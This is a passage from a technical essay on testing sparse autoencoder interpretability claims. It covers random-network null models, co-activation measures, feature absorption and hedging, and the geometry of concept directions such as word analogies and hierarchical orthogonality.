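| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature. A close match is therefore very unlikely, but the SAE can still learn a useful partial match. Raising the limit to 0.95 allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular direction.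 At that limit, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, and these scores are stronger evidence of what a nearly random decoder can achieve.

In the editing test, a researcher replaces some latents on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to failure.

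On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there. One Llama baseline still scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing.

Probing has a different weakness. The test picks the best latent for each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, so some will match a concept by luck. Small differences in score are also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a real difference. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.016 for interpretability. If the same noise applies here, a single pair of runs could not establish the 0.03 gap in probing, but the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably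 real.

Korznikov and colleagues' statistics suggest that "match" is a little too strong. In 30 comparisons with three seeds each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. But the advantage was often small, which the trained SAEs' scores alone could not have shown. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

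They also tried both kinds of random direction. Matching the directions to the data's covariance raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57 with a frozen decoder, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 with a frozen encoder. A null that matches the data more closely isn't always harder to beat, so researchers may need to try both kinds.

### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes a test to catch some of them.

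The researcher first chooses a number $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. The next step is to run the whole method on the real network to get $T_{obs}$, and on $B$ random networks to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the real one, plus one.

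Suppose a researcher looks for a ring of weekdays by searching a dictionary for the seven latents that come closest to an even ring, and the best set scores 0.90. The researcher then randomises the network 99 times, trains a new SAE each time and repeats the search. If the best ring scores at least 0.90 in three of the 99 randomised networks, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the real network were no different from the random ones in this respect, a p-value this low would occur at most 4% of the time.

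The researcher has to repeat the search for rings in each random network. Comparing the best ring in the real network with seven arbitrary latents from each random one would produce a very small p-value for almost any ring.

The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is enough for one planned test at the usual threshold of 0.05. But a researcher who tests 1,000 relations and divides the threshold by 1,000 would need at least 19,999 random networks. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one GPU, and at that rate training even 99 SAEs would take about 50 days. A single test of a summary, such as the share of all proposed relations that hold, is more practical.

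*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests nulls that take less compute, including a random rotation of the activations. A rotation leaves every angle between directions unchanged, so it would be useless for testing angles.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT and on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers still contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the tokens.

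A third demonstration shows how the choice of null affects what a comparison tests. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. This null therefore tested what the later layers added, whereas randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training produced the geographic information at all.

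A low p-value does not rule out other artifacts, such as absorption. Absorption can occur only if there is a feature such as "starts with S" for a more specific latent to absorb. A random network may not represent a word's first letter in a form that an SAE can pick up. The misleading relation between "starts with S" and "short" could then appear only in the trained network and pass the test.

### The same nulls applied to relations

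Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and the salmon demonstrations mostly scored one latent or one probe at a time. The editing test can change many latents together, but it doesn't check any stated relation between them. The angles between a frozen decoder's directions are all random, yet its best latents predicted concepts nearly as well as trained ones. Good probing scores therefore aren't evidence for a claim about angles.

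A few studies have tested relations against a null model. Sutter and colleagues found that random networks could pass a causal test if the map was flexible enough. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations behaved differently from artificial ones made by adding up latents without regard to how they are related. In the real activations, latents that were active together had an average cosine of about 0.29, whereas random directions would average zero. This suggests that real activations are more than arbitrary collections of latents, but it doesn't show whether the network or the SAE produced the pattern.

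The closest match to the work on single latents is *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Heap's. They trained one SAE on the input to part of a Pythia layer and another on that part's output, with 32 latents active on each side. For every token, they measured how much a small change in each active input latent would change each active output latent, which gives up to 1,024 effects. They wanted to know whether a few of these effects were large and the rest close to zero.

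The effects were more concentrated in the trained network than in one with random weights. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs and larger with SAEs that Farnik and colleagues had trained to keep the number of strong effects low. That training also concentrated the effects in the random network, though less successfully, so some of the pattern comes from the method. Because small changes can be a poor guide to large ones, the researchers also lowered input latents by a substantial amount. The original measurement closely predicted the result for 97.7% of pairs.

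This is encouraging for relational tests, because a relation between latents distinguished trained networks from random ones where interpretability scores often had not. But the finding covers only the overall pattern of effects and doesn't show which individual relations are real. None of these studies counted how often a particular kind of relation between named latents, such as a "French text" latent firing with latents for French words, appears in dictionaries trained on random networks.

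The count would probably be high for some relations. Suppose a random network yields one latent for the token "San" and another for "Francisco". The two will activate in the same passages in any new sample of similar text, because writers put the words together.

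## Features that fire together

Latents for "San" and "Francisco" fire in many of the same passages but never on the same token, so whether they co-activate depends on whether we compare tokens or passages. Two latents co-activate at the token level when both are active on the same token, and at the passage level when both are active anywhere in the passage, even hundreds of words apart. Image models divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so co-activation can be measured on a patch or on the whole image.

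Two latents can fire together often when counted by image but rarely when counted by patch. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and found latents that fire on the area around a rabbit but not on the rabbit. These latents stop firing when the rabbit is removed from the picture, so they don't simply detect background. Such a latent should often co-activate with a rabbit latent in the same image, but rarely on the same patch.

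### Measuring co-activation

Suppose latents A and B both fire in $n_{11}$ of $N$ passages. A fires without B in $n_{10}$ passages, B fires without A in $n_{01}$, and neither fires in $n_{00}$. Four common measures are the phi coefficient, Jaccard similarity, conditional probability and pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

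$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}, \qquad P(B \mid A) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}$$

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N\,n_{11}}{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})}$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, so it is 0 when the latents fire independently. Jaccard similarity is the number of passages in which both latents fire divided by the number in which at least one does. PMI compares how often the two fire together with how often they would by chance. A PMI of 3 bits means they fire together eight ($2^3$) times as often as they would by chance.

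If 1,250 of 10,000 passages are about mathematics, and latents A and B each fire in 80% of those and nowhere else, then each fires in 1,000 passages. If they fire independently within the mathematical passages, both fire in 80% of 80% of 1,250, which is 800.

| | All 10,000 passages | The 1,250 mathematical passages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.78 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P(B given A) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
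| PMI | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The phi of 0.78 comes entirely from the topic, even though it looks like a strong relation between the features. Feature A might respond to equals signs and feature B to the word "proof".

Jaccard similarity doesn't reveal the problem even within the mathematical passages, because it ignores passages where neither latent fires. The probability that B fires when A does reveals the problem only if the researcher compares it with how often B fires regardless of A, which is 10% of the time overall and 80% in the mathematical passages.

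The measures also depend on how common the latents are. If a general latent fires in 1,000 of the 10,000 passages and a specific one fires in 100 of those, the specific latent never fires without the general one, yet phi is only 0.30. PMI exaggerates the association between rare latents, so two latents that each fire only once, in the same passage, get a PMI of 13.3 bits. The conditional probability of one latent given another is misleadingly high when the first is nearly always on. Fel and colleagues found three such latents in DINOv2, which indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

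### Lobes

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for parallelograms among concept directions and also used co-activation to look for much larger groups of latents. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text and code, through Gemma 2 2B. For each block of 256 tokens, they recorded which of about 16,000 latents in a layer-12 SAE fired. They then calculated phi for every pair of latents and applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

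They called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they asked for two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third lobe mainly separated English scientific papers from short messages and dialogue. They also tried four other measures of co-activation, including Jaccard similarity, and each produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

The clustering used no information about the latents' decoder directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the latents again by the cosines between their directions and measured how well the two clusterings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the direction-based clusters.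 They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. On latents it hadn't seen, it beat a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These results reject the hypothesis that latents that fire together are scattered at random through the activation space. But the number of standard deviations shows how certain it is that some agreement exists, not how close the agreement is. Suppose each clustering divides 16,384 latents into two halves. With shuffled labels, the adjusted mutual information would typically vary by only about 0.00006, so a score of 0.06 would be more than 900 standard deviations from chance, even though only about 64% of the latents would fall into matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. The actual agreement may be much closer, but the figure of 954 standard deviations doesn't establish that.

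### Whether the text explains the lobes

Differences between code and prose can explain the lobes. The two use different words and symbols, so latents for curly brackets and semicolons will fire in the same blocks of text whatever the network has learned. Rejecting a random geometry doesn't rule out this explanation, because neither null keeps the topics of the text while removing what the network learned.

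The match between lobes and directions is more surprising, but the text could explain that too. Elhage and colleagues found that their small models tended to store correlated features at right angles. With less space, the models placed these features close together, and with even less, they merged them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar effect with realistic data. Under strong compression, features clustered by meaning because related features could help reconstruct one another. In such cases the network has learned the geometry, but the geometry reflects which things people tend to write about together.

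The architecture might also contribute. Language models mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so all the activations in a passage of code may share a component that marks the passage as code. This could happen to some extent even with random weights. Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tended to have a higher phi, and that this tendency was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. That is consistent with mixing playing a role, but it doesn't show whether training is responsible. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would help separate the effects of architecture and training. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

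The lobes are therefore good evidence that the dictionary's geometry reflects the broad topics of the text, but they give little support for any particular latent. A mislabeled latent that fires mostly on code will still end up in the code lobe. Real features and artifacts would pass this test at nearly the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### A weaker pattern in an image model

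Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2's activations for about 1.4 million images and found much less clustering. They examined the eigenvalues of the latents' co-activation matrix. If the latents formed a few distinct groups, a few eigenvalues should have been much larger than the rest, but the eigenvalues declined smoothly. The decline was slower than for random activity with the same sparsity and faster than for a shuffled version of the matrix. So the latents fired together in a non-random way but did not form clear clusters.

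How much two latents fired together was also a poor guide to how similar their directions were. Across pairs, the correlation was 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' result. They counted latents as firing together if both were active anywhere in a block of 256 tokens, and compared a small number of large groups. Fel and colleagues looked at single patches and individual pairs, where a broad division by topic may have little influence. Running both analyses on the same model would be worthwhile before concluding that language models have lobes and image models don't.

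### Groups tested by intervention

Deng, Hu and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, 2025) used co-activation to find groups of latents, then tested what the groups do. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as a request for the capital of China, preceded by three examples with other countries. They took the five most active latents on each token in each layer, and linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After they removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, the remaining links formed groups running through many layers.

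Some of these groups were very consistent. The main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the country's capital or its currency. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China group and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model gave "Abuja" as the capital. On prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups, swapping one country for another worked 96% of the time on average, compared with 75% for swapping the word to be translated and 48% for swapping one verb for another. For the verb "possess" the rate was only 6%.

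The correlation threshold is less strict than it looks, because two latents that fire only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1 across the prompt, whatever they represent. The interventions are therefore much stronger evidence than the co-activation. But the interventions apply to a whole group, which can have the expected effect even if some of its latents are irrelevant or badly labelled. None of the groups from the prompts about Spain contained a latent whose label mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" contained latents labelled as being about Scotland.

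### Splitting

All of these analyses assume that a latent fires when the underlying feature is present and not otherwise. Training an SAE can make this assumption false in several ways, and each changes which latents fire together.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split in a layer-0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

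They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to identify. But it affects measures of co-activation. Suppose two latents fire in the same 1,000 of 10,000 passages, so that phi is 1. If a larger dictionary splits one of them into two latents that fire in 500 passages each, phi between either new latent and the unsplit one is 0.69, even though the network hasn't changed. The two new latents also never fire together, which a researcher might mistake for an opposition the network had learned between two features.

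Strong co-activation can even be a sign that latents need further work. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes training an SAE with a penalty on latents that can be broken down into others, and uses lower phi coefficients as one sign that the new latents are more elementary. Better reconstruction can't explain the improvement, since the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. *MetaSAEs* also argues that a change in firing rates alone can't affect phi. That is right for independent latents, whose phi is always zero, but the maximum phi for related latents depends on their rates, as in the example of the general and specific latents. The paper's finding that firing rates were similar in both dictionaries is better evidence that a change in rates didn't cause the lower phi.

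### Absorption

In absorption, as in the S-words example, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's direction and the general latent stops firing. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present in 5% of activations, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a mixture of the two features.

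As in dictionary B, the two latents never fire together even though the features do. The features have a phi of 0.40, while the latents have a phi of −0.11.

In a layer-3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for "short" did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

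They then tested whether the model used this contribution to spell the word. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the "starts with S" direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the "short" latent encoded the first letter as well as the word.

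Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others. It was more common in wide and very sparse SAEs. They measured it as the share of tokens on which a probe correctly detected the first letter, but the letter's own latents did not fire and a single other latent carried the first-letter information instead. This measure misses cases in which several latents carry that information together or the letter's own latent fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher.

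Passage-level measures tend to hide absorption. A block of 256 tokens that contains "short" will nearly always contain other words starting with S, so the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent will both fire somewhere in it. Phi computed across blocks could therefore look normal even though the two latents never fire on the same token.

### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE's dictionary is too small to give a feature its own latent, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. They called this hedging.

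For example, suppose 25 of 100 activations contain an "animal" feature and 5 of those also contain a "dog" feature. The features each have strength 1 and are at right angles, and the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along "animal", it leaves an error of 1 on each of the 5 dogs, for a total of 5. If its direction includes about a quarter as much "dog" as "animal", it reconstructs the other animals slightly worse and the dogs much better, and the total error falls to about 3.8. Chanin and colleagues got roughly the same ratio of "dog" to "animal" when they trained an SAE with one latent on features with these frequencies.

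An SAE can also mix two features that don't form a hierarchy. This can happen when one feature is merely more likely in the presence of the other, although a strong enough sparsity penalty sometimes prevents it. If one feature is less likely when the other is present, the latent for the other acquires a negative amount of the first. In these toy examples, an SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

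For real models nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose whatever the new ones represented. The researchers measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the smaller SAEs, but even the largest showed some. In one case the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute in such links.

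Hedging can make latents fire together more often than the underlying features do. If a "bread" latent includes some of the "butter" feature, it may fire weakly when butter appears without bread, making the two features seem more closely related than they are.

Hedging might also help to explain the lobes. If a dictionary has no latent for "this passage is code", latents that fire in code could reduce the reconstruction error by tilting towards the missing direction. They would then point in similar directions because of how the SAE was trained, and both of Li and colleagues' null hypotheses would be rejected in that case too.

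*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The SAE can use one latent for both, so perfect co-occurrence, the strongest relation two features could have, may leave no pair of latents to test.

### Small changes of meaning

If latents behaved like a list of the properties present, adding a property would add latents and leave the others active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on 200 nouns by adding up to five adjectives to each, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They compared the latents active on the noun before and after each addition. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected most of the original latents to remain.

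Typically 20–60% of the latents stopped firing, and more stopped as the researchers added more adjectives. The pattern was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If each latent independently had a 40% chance of being lost, both latents in a given pair would keep firing only 36% of the time. A relation between two latents can therefore be much less stable than either latent.

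Bolik and colleagues checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation by applying the same SAE to previous layers. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% had been active earlier. When these latents disappeared from the noun, about 80% had a value close to zero before the SAE applied its cutoff, and few had a strongly negative one. Most of them therefore seem to have faded rather than been suppressed.

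Absorption probably explains some of the losses, because a latent for "yellow shovel" could replace one for "shovel". But Bolik and colleagues saw similar trends in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. They also judged interference from the adjectives' directions too small to explain the losses on its own.

Another possibility is that some of the latents were never about shovels. For example, a latent that detects a noun directly after "a" should stop firing when "yellow" comes between them. The lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that remained, which is weak evidence that their labels described them less well. The experiment shows that the active latents aren't a stable list of an object's properties, but not that every lost latent was an artifact.

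In artificial data, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently large SAEs behaved almost like such a list. The latents for two features presented together were nearly the same as the combined latents for each feature alone. But those features occurred independently, and Chanin and colleagues also found no absorption when features were independent. The result may not hold for correlated features like those in real text.

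Even rewording a text without changing its meaning can deactivate latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they raised the number of latents the SAE keeps per activation from 32 to 128, the rate for rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary width made little difference.

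The main cause seems to be that many rare latents only just make the cutoff, so a slight change in wording can let others take their place. In the paraphrase, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. A researcher who finds that two rare latents no longer fire together should therefore check how close they were to the cutoff before deciding their relation was spurious.

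Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to keep the original latents ranked above their nearest rivals in paraphrases, which raised the rate for rare latents by 8.83 percentage points. This training should make the latents easier to work with, but it may also stabilise artifacts, so stability under paraphrase becomes weaker evidence that a latent is real.

### Possible repairs

The most direct way to remove the effect of topic is to calculate co-activation within each topic. In the example with 1,250 mathematical passages, this reduces phi from 0.78 to 0. The Pile labels each document by its source, so researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' analysis within code or within scientific papers. They could also fit an Ising model, which estimates the link between each pair of latents after accounting for the other latents.

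The topic labels must not come from the latents being tested. Suppose a researcher defines the mathematical passages as those in which A or B fires. This leaves out the 50 mathematical passages in which neither fires, and phi within the topic becomes −0.2, although the latents are independent. With broad labels, a relation within mathematics may still come from the difference between algebra and geometry. If the network itself detects mathematics and uses that to activate both latents, controlling for the topic will remove a real relation.

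Testing on a held-out corpus helps little unless the corpus breaks the connection with the topic, for example by containing only mathematics. Phi between A and B is 0.78 when one in eight passages is mathematical. It would fall only to 0.67 if half were, and rise to about 0.80 if very few were, so most general collections of text would appear to confirm the relation.

Neither of these repairs helps with absorption, which requires training a different dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. A "starts with S" latent in the smallest dictionary therefore still has to fire on "short" when the latent for "short" exists only in a larger dictionary. But the smallest dictionary is narrow, so reducing absorption this way increases hedging.

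Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training. In a toy example with one general feature and three specific ones, the right weight gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but not all, over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and colleagues don't expect a single setting to remove both problems for every feature.

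*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the SAE to choose its latents by matching pursuit. This method picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the one that best fits what is left. In tests on an artificial hierarchy, it preserved both the similarities between features at the same level and the orthogonality between levels, while existing SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not.

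The S-words show a limit of this approach. If matching pursuit can pick only one latent, training still favors dictionary B, the wrong one, as it does in any SAE limited to one active latent. If it can pick two, both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, so training favors neither.

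## Angles and parallelograms between concept directions

Co-activation depends on the text that researchers run through a network, but the directions in a trained dictionary or word embedding stay fixed. Researchers can therefore look for relations between directions without running any text. If a network represents "female counterpart of" in one consistent way, the step from "man" to "woman" should be the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen":

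$$\text{woman} - \text{man} \approx \text{queen} - \text{king}.$$

The four words then form a parallelogram. Another common prediction is that two directions meet at a particular angle, such as a right angle between the direction for "animal" and the direction for whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals.

A linear change of coordinates can change angles, but it preserves parallelograms. The matrix $A$ that earlier turned a right angle into an angle with a cosine of 0.71 would turn any parallelogram into another parallelogram, because if $b - a = d - c$, then $Ab - Aa = Ad - Ac$. Anyone who claims that two directions are at right angles therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

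### King, man, woman and queen

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that word2vec, their method for learning word embeddings from text, could solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to woman as king is to", they computed king − man + woman and found that the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result was "queen". Many researchers took high scores on such analogies as evidence that embeddings store relations as consistent offsets between word vectors.

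The test normally excludes the three input words as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, dropped this rule for a standard set of analogies in 14 categories. The nearest word was the equivalent of "king" in 93% of cases and the equivalent of "woman" in another 5%, so it was almost never the right answer.

Even with the rule in place, a correct answer need not come from a consistent offset. Linzen ignored the offset and answered with the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This scored 70% on plurals, because a plural such as "bananas" is often the closest word to its singular. Reversing the offset still scored 45%. Over all categories, the full method scored about 60% and the nearest-neighbour method about 24%, so the offset helped, but much less than the headline score suggested. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*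 (2025), a survey, also reports that accuracy falls as the words in each pair become less alike.

A consistent offset should also work equally well in both directions. But when Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 90% (capital to country) to 53% (country to capital). For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%. Part of this second drop is unavoidable, since many cities share a state and can't all be at the same offset from it.

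Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out what the test demands when the input words are allowed as answers. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write $o_1$ for woman − man and $o_2$ for queen − king. The result, king + $o_1$, is closer to "queen" than to "king" only if

$$(\text{king} + o_1)\cdot o_2 > 0.$$

Because "king" and "queen" have the same length, $\text{king}\cdot o_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|o_2\|^2$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that their cosine exceeds 0.5. In the word2vec embeddings that Fournier and colleagues examined, offsets for the same relation had small but mostly positive cosines. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space almost never have a cosine as high as 0.3, yet a cosine of 0.3 would fail the stricter test, so that test could reject a real relation. The original test could pass a relation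 with no consistent offset.

Comparing the offsets directly requires a suitable null model. Suppose each country's vector is the sum of a shared "country" part and its own part, each capital's vector is the sum of a shared "capital" part and its own part, and all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing then have a cosine of 0.5, and so do the swapped offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris. This embedding separates countries from capitals but contains no information about which capital belongs to which country. If Paris instead shared France's own part, and Beijing shared China's, the correct offsets would have a cosine of 1 and the swapped offsets a cosine of 0.

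Fournier and colleagues built a test on this contrast. For each of 40 relations, they compared the offsets of correct word pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their score is the probability that two correct offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no difference. They found that the separation between classes of words may account for part of the success on analogies, but several popular embeddings also passed this stricter test, so some of the parallelograms are real, though only approximate.

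### A search for parallelograms among latents

Li and colleagues, whose work on lobes is described in the discussion of co-activation, also looked for parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted the decoder directions of latents in pairs and used a clustering algorithm to group similar differences. If "capital of" were a consistent step, the differences between countries and their capitals should have formed a cluster. They also looked for trapezoids, in which the steps point the same way but have different lengths.

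The search returned mostly noise. To understand why, Li and colleagues examined word pairs with known relations, using the model's activations in an early layer, where many latents correspond to single tokens. The activations for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should have formed a parallelogram or trapezoid, but were far from either shape. The largest source of variation among the differences within pairs was mainly word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

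They then used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions along which groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. Each group contained the difference vectors for one relation. Projecting the activations onto these directions made the groups much tighter and the parallelograms much better.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because LDA used the relation labels to choose the directions. Suppose there are ten relations with 50 word pairs each. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the 500 difference vectors will normally be linearly independent, so however the pairs are grouped, even at random, some projection sends all 50 differences in each group to a single point. Li and colleagues report no control with shuffled labels. A more convincing test would choose the projection using some of the word pairs and check whether the remaining pairs also formed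 parallelograms.

Removing only the word-length direction would be much safer. A researcher can define that direction without knowing the relations, and deleting one direction out of 2,304 can't turn random differences into tight groups. But whether a feature is a distraction depends on the task. A model that has to break lines at a fixed width, for example, needs to represent word length.

The failed search for parallelograms among latents doesn't show that the latents are artifacts either. A dictionary might represent a queen with one latent for "royal" and another for "female". It would then have no "queen" latent for the fourth corner, even though it had captured the relation better than a dictionary with a latent for each word.

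### A right angle between parent and child

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived a prediction about angles from what a concept's direction should do. They studied only the last step of a language model, where the model compares a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far with an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next token:

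$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes the log odds of one token against another by $v\cdot(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$. An "animal" vector should make all animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "parrot", so it must be at right angles to $\gamma(\text{dog}) - \gamma(\text{parrot})$.

This also fixes the length of the vector. Every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and Park and colleagues choose the vector's length so that this dot product equals its squared length. Words for anything else must have a dot product of zero. They then prove that, if such vectors exist, a parent concept is at right angles to what distinguishes its child from it:

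$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). "Mammal" and "bird" each add a component at right angles to "animal". The cosine between them is 0.8 because they share the "animal" component.

The prediction holds only in suitable coordinates. Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, are at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

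$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening centres the token vectors on zero and rescales them so that they spread equally in every direction. The model's predictions stay the same as long as $\lambda(x)$ undergoes the matching inverse transformation. With centring alone, parents and children no longer showed the predicted right angles.

They tested the prediction on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that each had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. For each concept, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to estimate a direction along which its words had similar, large readings. They then checked each direction on words they had held out. Those words had about the predicted reading on average,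 while random words had readings near zero. When they shuffled the vectors among tokens, the held-out words also had readings near zero. This is good evidence that the token vectors encode membership of most WordNet categories.

For three pairs of concepts, they also calculated how adding a parent contrast would change the model's predictions. The table gives the mean change in log odds and its standard deviation across word pairs.

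| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
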